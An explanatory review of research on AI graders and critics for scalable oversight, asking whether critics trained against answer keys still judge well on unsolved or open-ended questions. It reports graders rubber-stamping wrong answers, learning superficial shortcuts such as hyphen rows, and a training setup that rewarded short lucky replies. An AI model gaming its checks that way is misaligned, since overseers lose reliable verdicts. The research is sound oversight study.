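# Do graders trained with answer keys work on questions that have none?

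## Graders, answer keys and what transfer would mean

In AI research, a grader is a person or model that judges the quality or correctness of an answer. Papers also call it a judge, a verifier or a validator. A critic is a grader that also says what is wrong with the answer and where. Many graders use an answer key, a set of reference answers known or assumed to be correct. Others grade reference-free, seeing only the question and the answer. Researchers have recently trained language models to criticise answers by comparing them with correct solutions, hoping the models will then grade well without those solutions. This would require transfer, which means that a skill the grader learned on one kind of question still works on another, especially on questions that have no key.

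A short problem shows how much an answer key contributes. A sequence begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The task is to find the largest whole number that does not exceed the sequence's limit. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) includes a language model's solution that equates the limit with the plain average of the first 2020 terms, 1010.5, and gives 1010 as the answer.

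This solution takes a few seconds to grade with a correct one beside it. The correct solution ends in 1347, so 1010 is wrong. The mistake is that this solution weights all the starting terms equally. The correct one gives them unequal weights, because the first term enters only one of the new averages and the 2020th enters 2020 of them.

Without the correct solution, a grader has to question a step that sounds right. It could test a small case, if it thought to. If a sequence starts with 1 and 2 and each new term is the average of the last two, the next terms are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.625, and the sequence approaches about 1.67 rather than the plain average of 1.5. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, accepted the solution when grading it without a key. Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model, mainly by having it imitate the verdicts and comments it produces when given a reference solution.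 The trained version rejected the answer of 1010 without a key. It correctly commented that repeated averaging leads to a different limit, but gave neither the limit nor the weights.

A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and an answer key is much better at exposing a wrong verdict than a wrong reason. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which its trained critic checks a solution to a problem about four consecutive positive even numbers whose sum is a perfect square, y². One step asserts that y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. The critic rejects the step on the ground that y only has to be even, and the paper presents this as a success. But the assertion is true. If x is the smallest of the four numbers, the sum is 4(x + 3), and since x is even, y must be twice an odd number, which makes y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. The first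 case is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where y is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. A strict marker might still fail the step for being badly argued, but the critic failed it for being false.

### Why developers want graders

Developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings. People score or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. If the raters do not check carefully, the model can learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong. Careful checking is slow, and for some work it is hardly possible. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs, for each law, whether the company broke it. Confirming a single yes-or-no verdict could mean reading the records again.

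The same problem arises in software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems now produce code faster than people can thoroughly review it. According to a talk of the same title, a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI. Supervising models on work that people cannot easily check is called scalable oversight.

The first trained critics learned from people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques. Labellers with a model's help spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code, using contractors' ratings of critiques. Most of those critiques were of programs in which the contractors had planted bugs.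 On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Both methods need people who can tell a good critique from a bad one, and such people become scarcer as the work gets harder. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human rater with an answer key. In its method, contrastive critique, the model writes its own training critiques by comparing answers with correct solutions.

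### Four tests of transfer

The claim that a critic trained with an answer key does well "without a key" can describe at least four situations, and papers often don't distinguish them.

In a **hidden-key** test, the researchers have an answer key that the grader does not see, so they can count the grader's mistakes. Most published tests are of this kind because they are the easiest to score.

In a **new subject** test, the grader trains on one subject, such as mathematics, and then grades another, such as chemistry, for which the researchers still hold a key. Wu and Raghunathan instead repeated their training recipe on a science benchmark. With the trained critic's help, a small model's success rate on the hardest problems rose from 1.5% to 21.0%. They read this as a sign of a general capability. The result shows that the recipe works in two subjects, but not that a grader trained in one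 can grade the other.

An **unsolved question** has a correct answer, but as far as anyone knows nobody has found it. The question need not be famous. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, asked, for example, about the median performance of a class of solar cells across the literature. That median had a definite value before anyone worked it out, but the questions had no answer key until the answers were computed from a database of 45,441 device records.

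**The open-ended task.** Many different answers are acceptable, and they differ in quality. An essay is the standard case.

A grader that does well on questions whose answer key is hidden from it may still do badly on unsolved questions, partly because unsolved questions tend to be harder. If a question has a key, somebody has managed to answer it, so a capable grader may be able to answer it too and then judge other people's answers against its own. This would look like skill at grading, but it would stop working at about the point where the grader could no longer solve the problems.

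McAleese and colleagues ran into something like this limit. They gave contractors pairs of programs for hard competition problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and asked them which one passed. The model had needed many attempts to produce a passing program, and a single critique from the critic did not significantly help the contractors. This was an early critic, and the researchers did not try giving it more computing time, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. It is still relevant, because a quick look may not be enough to check an answer that took a lot of searching to find.

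A grader's error rate on unsolved questions is also unknown until someone uses another method to check the answers it passed. Researchers can test it on surrogate questions, hard ones with known answers, but these have been solved, so its error rate on them may differ from its rate on unsolved questions.

Open-ended tasks pose a different problem for a critic trained with correct solutions, because it has learned to find where an answer goes wrong. Two good essays can disagree on every point without either being wrong, and a mediocre essay may contain no errors. A grader that treats difference from a reference answer as a fault will mark down originality.

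Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to state how unsolved and open-ended work differ. Let X be the question and Y the desired output. The reliability ceiling of the task is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes. What remains splits in two:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ.

The first term, δᵣ, comes from information that the question lacks but somebody could supply, such as further test results that can settle a diagnosis. The second, δᵤ, comes from matters of taste and context that have no fixed value. Both are zero for a formal proof. They are also zero for an unproved conjecture, because its statement already determines whether a given proof is valid, and only the work of proving it is missing. For creative writing, δᵤ is above zero, and no extra information or effort can remove it.

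A grader's verdict on an unsolved question may one day be proved right or wrong, but no later discovery will reveal the correct essay. Majumdar calls tasks like essay writing "unverifiable", which is too strong a word for grading essays. Two examiners who would have written different essays can agree on which of two scripts is better, and comparative judgement builds scales from such decisions. An essay grader can therefore be checked against people, but only on quality, which people judge imperfectly.

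### Counting a grader's mistakes

Take 100 answers, of which 20 are right. The base rate of right answers is 20%. A grader goes through them with these results:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of passed answers that are right, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of right answers that the grader passes, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The ten wrong answers it passed are false passes.

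For critics, precision and recall usually refer to faults. A precise critic reports few false faults, and one with high recall misses few real ones. McAleese and colleagues found a tradeoff between the two. Critiques that listed more problems caught more of the bugs but also contained more invented ones.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate of right answers. If the pile had 720 more wrong answers and the grader still passed one wrong answer in eight, it would pass the same 15 right answers along with 100 wrong ones, and its precision would drop from 60% to 13%. Right answers to unsolved questions are presumably rare, so a grader that looked dependable on a balanced set of solved questions could pass mostly wrong answers on unsolved ones.

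Raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the truth, has a related weakness. The grader in the table agrees with the truth on 85 answers out of 100. One that failed everything without reading it would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two graders who each pass half of all answers at random will agree half the time. If two graders with those pass rates agree on 80% of answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the table, chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.57. This is lower than in the first case, even though raw agreement is higher.

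The numbers in the table are close to real ones. Han and colleagues collected 4,530 answers to their solar-cell questions from six AI systems, of which 20.4% were right, and had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, grade them with and without the key:

| Claude Opus 5.5 | Raw agreement | Kappa | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
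| Question and answer only | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The keyless grader reached 84.9% agreement, but failing every answer would have scored 79.6%. Its precision, calculated from the published rates, is about 62%. Giving it passages from the scientific literature barely helped (kappa 0.576), because a few excerpts cannot confirm a median over hundreds of papers.

Claude's rate of false passes also varied with the system that produced the answers. It passed between 6% and 11% of wrong answers from systems that searched text, and 46.6% of those from a system that queried the database directly. The example with the extra 720 answers assumed a constant rate, so it may be too optimistic. Claude had no special training as a critic in this experiment, so the results show what is lost without an answer key, not whether training transfers.

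### Agreement between graders is not correctness

Graders are reliable if they agree with each other, or with themselves on a second reading, and valid if their grades are right. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error, or bias, reduces validity. They argue that research on AI graders has concentrated on reliability and neglected validity.

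In Han and colleagues' data, graders could agree with themselves or each other and still be wrong. When Claude graded a sample of 300 answers a second time without the key, it repeated 97.3% of its verdicts, yet it was wrong about nearly a third of the right answers. Two smaller graders, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, agreed without a key on which of the six systems was best. They chose the one that answered from memory with no sources, but only 4.2% of its answers were right, the lowest share of the six.

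A grader can estimate average accuracy correctly while misgrading individual answers. When Claude was given the literature passages, it estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, because the correct answers it rejected happened to cancel out the incorrect ones it accepted.

A reference answer tends to improve both graders' accuracy and their agreement with each other, and the two need to be measured separately. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average accuracy across 11 AI graders rose from 72.3% to 79.1% when they had a strong reference answer, and agreement between pairs of graders rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Human contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they also agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug.

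Some of that extra agreement would probably appear even if the reference were wrong, since all the graders would be relying on the same mistake. An unsolved question has no key to reveal the mistake, so we can measure how reliably graders agree but not whether they are correct. Graders that learned from the same key may agree only because they share its blind spots.

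## SCRIT: a critic trained with correct solutions and tested without them

Contrastive critique comes from a method called SCRIT, short for self-evolving critic. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model can become a better critic without a person or stronger model to teach it. Their paper, *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, is another version of the one that introduced SCRIT. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and worked on mathematics, where most problems have a definite answer.

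When the model critiqued solutions without a reference, it often approved wrong steps without really checking them, which Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping. To address this, they showed the model a correct solution first. Two correct solutions to a problem can look quite different, but Tang and colleagues argue that both rest on the same concepts and key steps, so a model that has been given one to analyse should be better at finding where another attempt goes wrong.

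### Building the training set

SCRIT's problems came from NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 problems from elementary to olympiad level. Some of its solutions are wrong, so the researchers made their own answer key. A specialised maths model solved the problems using computing tools, a second model scored each solution, and the answer went into the key if the score passed a threshold. This left 452,000 problems. When people checked 100 of the answers, about 85% were right.

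Seven language models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, then each wrote one solution to every problem. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. Only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution stayed in. With a cap on the number of solutions from any one model, this gave 665,000 solutions, half of them right. Because Qwen checked only the final answers, a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning could later serve as a reference.

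SCRIT pairs each solution with a randomly chosen correct one. A correct solution gets a different correct solution as its partner, which gives the model practice in approving work that departs from the reference. The model then writes its critique in four stages:

1. It analyses the reference solution, noting the main concepts, the critical steps and the likely pitfalls.
2. It goes through the other solution step by step and stops at the first error.
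3. It gives a verdict, which states whether the solution is correct and, if not, which step is the first wrong one.
4. It writes a correction, which follows the original up to the error and then finishes the problem properly.

SCRIT then filters the critiques with a step called self-validation. The same model sees only the problem and the correction, and SCRIT keeps the critique if the model finds no error in the correction. Of the 665,000 critiques, 342,000 (51.4%) passed.

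For the training itself, Tang and colleagues used 170,000 critiques, half of them about right solutions and half about wrong ones. The input is the problem p and the solution s, without the reference. The target is the step-by-step critique e, the verdict l and the correction t, without the analysis of the reference. Training minimises

−Σ log f(e, l, t | p, s),

where f is the probability that the model assigns to its output. In other words, training makes the model more likely to write the critique when it sees only the problem and the solution.

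### One problem, from solution to training example

The sequence problem from the previous section, in which each new term is the average of the 2020 before it, can show what each step does. Suppose one of the seven models writes a two-step solution. In step 1, the model observes that each new term is an average of earlier ones and concludes that the sequence approaches a limit. In step 2, it claims that averaging leaves the mean unchanged, and so arrives at 1010.

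The key has 1347, so this solution counts as wrong. SCRIT draws a correct solution to go with it. That solution takes any 2020 consecutive terms, multiplies the oldest by 1, the next by 2 and so on up to 2020 for the newest, and adds the results. When the window moves forward by one term, every old term loses one unit of weight, which lowers the total by the sum of the 2020 terms. The new term is that sum divided by 2020, and it enters with a weight of 2020, so the total stays the same. If L is the limit, then

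L × (1 + 2 + … + 2020) = 1² + 2² + … + 2020²,

which gives L = 4041/3 = 1347.

In the first stage, the model would identify the weighted sum as the central idea and treating all the terms equally as the obvious mistake. It would then approve step 1 and reject step 2, because the plain mean does change as the window moves, and give the verdict "incorrect, first error in step 2". The correction keeps step 1, uses the weighted sum and gets 1347. The model then rereads the correction without the reference, and if it finds no error, the critique goes into the training set.

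The finished training example has the problem and the wrong solution as its input. Neither includes a weighted sum, but the target output uses one. Ideally, the model learns to look for such an idea itself, but it might learn only to write like a critic who has already seen the answer.

A model that can see the correct answer can also reach the right verdict without finding the error. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved every intermediate step and then declared the final answer wrong. The filter is meant to remove such critiques. According to the published formula, however, it never compares the correction with the key, and relies on the same kind of reference-free reading that led to rubber-stamping. It can therefore pass a wrong correction that looks right, or reject a right one that the model cannot follow.

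### Results with the key hidden

In the main test, the trained critic received a problem and a solution, and scored a point if its correction ended in the right answer. The test covered eight datasets, five in maths and three in science, with solutions from three sources. A separate test measured how well the critic located errors that people had marked in maths solutions. The critic was compared with OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best critics available.

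| Test | Before training | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting deliberately wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Correcting a balanced mix | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Correcting the model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Finding the first error (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The F1 score in the last row combines two rates. If a is the share of flawed solutions that the critic handles correctly and b is the share of sound ones, then F1 = 2ab / (a + b), so a critic that approves everything scores zero. Tang and colleagues changed the usual scoring to let the critic place an error one step away from where the human annotator did, because it is often debatable where an error begins. They also required a correction that reaches the right answer, because a critic can find an error and still fail to fix it. In one handshake problem, the critic named the same faulty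 step as the annotator, but its correction gave 22 handshakes when the answer was 12.

Requiring a correction filters out lucky guesses, but it also makes all four tests partly measure problem-solving. A critic that ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch could do very well. One that identified 1010 as wrong but could not find 1347 would get no credit. With deliberately wrong solutions, the critic does not even need to decide whether there is an error, because there always is one.

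The balanced mix is more informative, because a critic can lose points there by making right solutions wrong. If half of the mix was right, as the name suggests, and the wrong half was about as hard to correct as the deliberately wrong solutions, the averages imply that the model left 76% of right solutions right before training and 74% afterwards. On these assumptions, the improvement came entirely from correcting wrong solutions, and the trained critic was no better at recognising right ones.

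The gain on the model's own solutions was small, and most of it came from one dataset. The score on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in science and technical subjects, rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. Scores on the other seven datasets rose by 0.2 points on average. Testing the model on its own solutions is closest to the intended use, in which a model has to catch the mistakes of a system as capable as itself.

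### What the key adds

Fine-tuning a model on its own critiques might help even without a reference, for instance by teaching it to work through every step. To separate this effect from that of the key, Tang and colleagues trained the same model on three kinds of critique, using identical problems and solutions. SCRIT produced the contrastive critiques. A "direct" critic wrote critiques without a reference, and a "bug-injection" critic put errors into correct solutions and then criticised the results. The correction figures are averages over the three sources of solutions.

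| Critiques used for training | Correction accuracy | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Direct, no reference | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Bug injection | 49.0% | Unstable |
| Contrastive | 58.3% | 45.1 |

Direct critiques account for 2.1 of the 5.3 points gained in correction, but only 0.9 of the 7.3 points gained in error-finding. So the reference mattered most for finding where a solution goes wrong, which is the task closest to grading. It also kept helping as the data grew, with the contrastive critic still improving at 170,000 examples after the direct critic had levelled off.

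Training on injected bugs left the model worse at correcting solutions than it had been before. Bug injection is attractive in principle because whoever plants an error knows exactly where it is, and McAleese and colleagues had good results when human contractors planted bugs in programs. Here the language model planted the errors, which were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips or confused variables. Practice on these did not prepare the critic for the subtler mistakes in real solutions.

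The filter also improved error-finding. In an experiment with 10,000 training examples, contrastive critiques gave an error-finding F1 of 40.2 with the filter and 37.2 without it, slightly below the untrained model's 37.8. At this scale, seeing the reference improved error-finding only when the model also discarded its weaker critiques.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the answer key, because the researchers also used the key to choose problems and balance right and wrong solutions in the direct critic's training set. They also did not test a version in which the model wrote critiques without a reference and they kept only those whose verdicts matched the key. That test would have shown whether the model needs to see a correct solution while it writes, or whether discarding critiques with wrong verdicts afterwards is enough.

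Research on problem-solving models gives some reason to want that control. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) examines a method in which a maths model learns from a copy of itself that can see a reference. Much of the improvement appeared even when the copy had no reference, and the extra benefit of having one varied with the model and the stage of training. SCRIT's correction figures fit this pattern fairly well, but its error-finding figures do not, perhaps because a reference helps in different ways with solving a problem and finding someone else's mistake.

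### Other subjects and harder problems

SCRIT was trained only on maths, so the three science datasets test whether its training transfers to a new subject. On the balanced mix, the average for science rose from 52.8% to 61.4%, while the average for the five maths datasets rose from 60.6% to 62.5%. Science gained more than maths, again because of MMLU-STEM, which rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. A critic that returned every solution in a balanced mix unchanged would score about 50%, so the untrained model must have been changing many correct solutions in this dataset to wrong ones. Part of the gain probably comes from the trained model doing this less often.

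The other two science datasets moved in opposite directions. Scores on ARC-C, which has school-level questions, rose from 85.2% to 90.1%. Scores on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, fell from 31.1% to 29.5%, well below what the critic would have scored by leaving every solution unchanged. The critic repaired 25.3% of the deliberately wrong GPQA solutions, up from 16.3%. But each question has four options, so rejecting the given answer and guessing among the other three would have repaired 33%. By the same estimate as before, the share of right GPQA solutions that were still right after the critic's review fell from about 46% to about 34%. On questions it could not answer, the critic seems to have begun objecting more often without becoming much better at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones.

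The filter also left less training data on harder problems. It kept 91.8% of critiques on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 27.1% on olympiad problems. It kept 91.7% where the seven models had agreed most and 15.5% where they had given seven different answers. The second drop is partly because at most one of seven different answers can be right, so nearly all of those critiques concern wrong solutions, which are harder to criticise than right ones. But the filter also favours problems that the model could already handle, because it passes a critique only when the model, without a key, judges the correction to be right.

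Adding hard problems does not obviously help. With 10,000 training examples, choosing the easier problems first gave an error-finding F1 of 42.3, compared with 38.1 for choosing the harder ones first. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model writes more precise critiques where the concepts are well defined. The answer key may also contain more errors for harder problems, since a model had to solve them to produce it.

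SCRIT improved error-finding on hard problems, raising F1 from 25.5 to 32.5 on solutions to olympiad problems and from 20.0 to 27.8 on Omni-MATH, another competition set. So some of what the critic learned on easier problems carried over to harder ones. But every test item had a key, and unsolved questions could not enter the training set because SCRIT needs a right solution to pair with each wrong one. The experiments are therefore hidden-key tests, with a new subject in three of the eight datasets. For future work, the researchers proposed code and logic, where correctness can be checked, and warned that subjective judgements would need careful examination.

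### Later critics in mathematics

The method closest to SCRIT is Mirror-Critique, from *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They had a small language model critique solutions by comparing them with correct ones, and told it never to mention that it had a correct one. They kept a critique if its verdict agreed with the key, whereas SCRIT's filter relies on the model's own judgement. They then trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, first to imitate the critiques and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model wrote critiques without a reference and earned a reward whenever its verdict was right.

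The researchers used the critics to choose among 16 candidate solutions to each problem on five maths benchmarks. For the smaller model, the most common answer was right 55.7% of the time. Weighting the votes by the verdicts of a critic trained only to imitate contrastive critiques gave 55.5%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 58.2%. For the larger model, the three figures were 61.8%, 62.2% and 63.0%. Imitation alone therefore did little to help pick answers, but it was still necessary because the untrained models hardly ever produced a usable critique for reinforcement learning to reward.

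Imitation helped more with deciding when to abstain. Yang, Guo and colleagues gave each system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then reported the average as a percentage. With the smaller model, majority voting, which cannot abstain, scored 11.4, the imitating critic 20.5 and the fully trained critic 32.7. This is promising for questions without a key, where the most useful verdict is often that no answer can be trusted. However, the threshold for abstaining was the same throughout, and nobody has shown that it would suit harder questions.

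People also checked samples of 30 critiques and judged 77% to 80% of them accurate, although every one had the right verdict. About a fifth of the training critiques therefore gave faulty reasons for a correct conclusion. One example problem asks for the fewest games 16 football teams can play so that, among any three teams, two have played each other. A solution gave 65. The critique rejects this and states that the right calculation is 120 − 64 = 56, where 120 is the number of possible games and 64 is the most that can be left out. But the step that rejects the answer does not derive the 64, which a critic without the reference would have to work out.

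DeepCritic, the maths critic by Yang and colleagues, comes close to the control that SCRIT lacked. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticised each step of a solution without a reference solution, then looked at the step from another angle and criticised its own critique. The researchers kept the result only if its verdicts on all the steps matched human labels. Training on about 4,500 of these critiques, followed by reinforcement learning, made a 7-billion-parameter model better than GPT-4o at finding errors in maths. So a critic can learn without seeing correct solutions, as long as somebody knows which steps are right.

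DeepCritic also had a version that needed no human labels, though it still needed the final answer. It cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and counted how many attempts reached the known answer. It marked a step as the first error if every attempt continuing from that step failed and most attempts from the earlier steps succeeded. This version also discarded problems on which the original solutions were all right or all wrong, so it too lost the hardest problems.

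*RefCritic* (2025) supports the view that imitation is not enough. Supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce thorough critiques, but adding rewards did, both for correct verdicts and for critiques that helped another model improve its solution. The trained critic could also locate faulty steps, although it was trained without labels marking individual steps as right or wrong.

A bad critique can do harm. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. On GPQA, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the chance fell to 83.3%. They then trained the stronger model only on helpful critiques, which they identified partly by checking whether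 the revised answer was correct. That check isn't possible for an unsolved question.

### Graders for proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare, so a grader has to judge the argument. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked right or wrong. Some versions saw only the problem and the proof. Others also saw a reference proof or a mark scheme (written rules for awarding marks). The researchers then tested the graders on two other sets of proofs, 204 from recent olympiads and undergraduate contests and 429 from a collection of competition proofs called ProofBench. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall for the proofs that a grader passed.

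| Training | Grading | F1, 204 proofs | F1, 429 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No mark scheme | 37.2 | 54.8 |
| None | Mark scheme | 39.3 | 70.8 |
| No mark scheme | No mark scheme | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Mark scheme | Mark scheme | 56.7 | 76.5 |
| No mark scheme | Mark scheme | 73.4 | 70.2 |

Training without a mark scheme helped a great deal on both sets. The grader trained with a mark scheme, which could also consult one while grading, did worse than the one trained without on the 204 proofs but better on the set of 429. The table has no row for a grader trained with a mark scheme and tested without one, as in SCRIT, so the study does not test whether that arrangement works on proofs.

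Mahdavi and colleagues doubt that their graders learned to follow the mathematics. They also tested the graders on solutions to problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. For the grader that worked without a mark scheme, training changed precision from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise, and cut recall from 67.4% to 17.2%. The grader became stricter but not much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They suspect it had learned to spot superficial signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

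On test proofs from the same collection as the training data, a crude rule based on surface features agreed with the human markers 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle". It marked any other proof right if the proof contained a row of three hyphens, and wrong if it didn't. This worked because language models at the time were bad at geometry, and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens. A critic could learn similar rules from any collection in which style and correctness go together, and they would mislead it when the style of the answers changed.

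The same study includes a small example of grading when right answers are rare. GPT-5, since superseded but much stronger than the models in the table, graded 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems and passed seven. All 48 were wrong, so its precision was zero. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking a majority over five readings fixed this.

Later work got better results by widening the training data. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20,904 proofs, including reference proofs, reworded versions and proofs in which a model had filled in missing steps. Three language models made five judgments of each proof in total, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples of each type of proof, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 30 types audited because people and models disagreed on them too often. The grader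 itself never had a reference to grade against. At 32 billion parameters, it judged 82.4% of a human-marked test set correctly, up from 72.5% before training, and a smaller version also improved on two outside collections.

These results show that a grader can improve at judging proofs without a key. But this grader learned from verdicts rather than contrastive critiques, and requiring unanimity removes the proofs that models find hardest to judge. Untrained graders also tended to rubber-stamp proofs with short, superficial replies. One common reinforcement learning setup made this worse because it gave extra weight to short replies that happened to be right.

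### Code, agents and open-ended work

For code, running a program can replace checking it against a reference solution. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic this way. The critic first learns to write critiques from the results of running the code, then earns rewards when another model uses its critique to produce a program that passes the tests. This method needs no reference solution, but somebody still has to write tests that define a correct program.

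Some graders still need the reference when they are in use. *ExComm* (2026) gives its critic a correct solution along with the work of an AI agent that uses tools and searches the web, because the critic is prone to misjudge without facts such as the search results. Practice in finding errors would not fix this, since the critic cannot check facts it does not have.

There is less evidence on open-ended tasks, and none of it comes from a critic that learned on maths solutions and then moved to essays or conversation. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trained critics on dialogue and summarising as well as on maths and code, aiming for critiques that are useful for revision. The critics improved overall, most of all in maths and code, but in dialogue and summarising a simpler training method did about as well. Jin and colleagues also tried instruction-following,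 where their stronger model improved from 61.6% to 68.7%, but their benchmark, IFEval, consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. More recent work on open-ended answers often shows a reference only to a teacher copy of the grader during training. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), that reference is a list of criteria for each task.

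## No Free Labels: the same judges with a reference answer and without it

SCRIT and its successors try to train a model to grade well without a key. How much this training can help depends on how badly an untrained model grades without one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this by having the same graders judge the same responses with several kinds of reference answer and with none. The graders were general-purpose language models that followed a prompt and had no special training as critics.

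### The questions and the human verdicts

Most of the questions come from BFF-Bench, a set of 160 finance questions that professional analysts wrote for the study, with full solutions. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on 31 March in each of the next two years. The task is to work out how the lease affects the company's accounts for 2023. The expert spreads the $21,000 total evenly, which makes $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months to December. Because the company has paid only $3,000 by then, the expert also records $4,875 as owed. A response that reported the $3,000 payment as the year's expense might look reasonable to a grader that did not know the accounting rule.

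Another 40 questions come from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a popular benchmark for chatbots. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answers for these, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. One omits a minus sign when calculating the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), gets 0 instead of 3, and concludes that there is no triangle. The researchers corrected the faulty references before using them.

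Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not sure". The paper calls this collection VERDICTS. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no consensus or mostly chose "Not sure". For example, in the published *No Free Labels* data, one of GPT-4o's answers in a conversation about pension plans received one "Correct" and two "Not sure" marks. The remaining responses are therefore easier to classify than those a grader would see in practice.

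Five of the six models then served as graders. In one task they judged a single response right or wrong. In the other they saw one right and one wrong response to the same question and picked the one they judged right. They saw each pair in both orders, and if a grader changed its choice, the researchers recorded a tie. The graders worked with no reference, with their own answer to the question, or with the expert's answer. Two further conditions used bad references. The wrong reference was the expert's answer edited to reach a different conclusion in the same style, and the random reference came from another question.

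### Good grades for the questions a grader can answer

Since the graders had also answered the questions themselves, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each one had got right from those it had got wrong. These are GPT-4o's kappa scores for agreement with the human experts on pairs of responses:

| GPT-4o as grader | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
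| Questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions it had got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Ignoring ties, a grader with a kappa of 0.78 picks the right response about 89% of the time, and one with a kappa of 0.30 does so about 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The expert's answer made a modest difference on the questions GPT-4o could answer and a very large one on those it could not. Three of the other four graders showed the same pattern. The exception, Yi-1.5-34B, graded both kinds of question poorly without a reference, and the expert's answer helped it about equally on each. On the questions it had got wrong, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored −0.08 without a reference, no better than guessing, and 0.75 with the expert's answer.

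Having a model solve the problem before grading helps when its solution is right. When the solution is wrong, the grader compares both responses with a wrong answer, and a response that makes the same mistake looks correct. On pairs of responses to questions they had answered wrong, four of the five graders scored lower with their own answer as the reference than with no reference, and the fifth, Phi-4, scored the same. Some of these drops are small compared with the margins of error.

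An average over all the questions hides this. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer first instead of grading without a reference, its F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.94 on pairs from questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.62 to 0.54 on the others. The score over all pairs still rose, from 0.82 to 0.86, because roughly three-quarters of them came from questions it could answer. With equal numbers of both kinds, the two methods would score about the same. Writing an answer first would lower the score if a larger share of the questions were ones GPT-4o couldn't answer, as nearly all unsolved questions would be.

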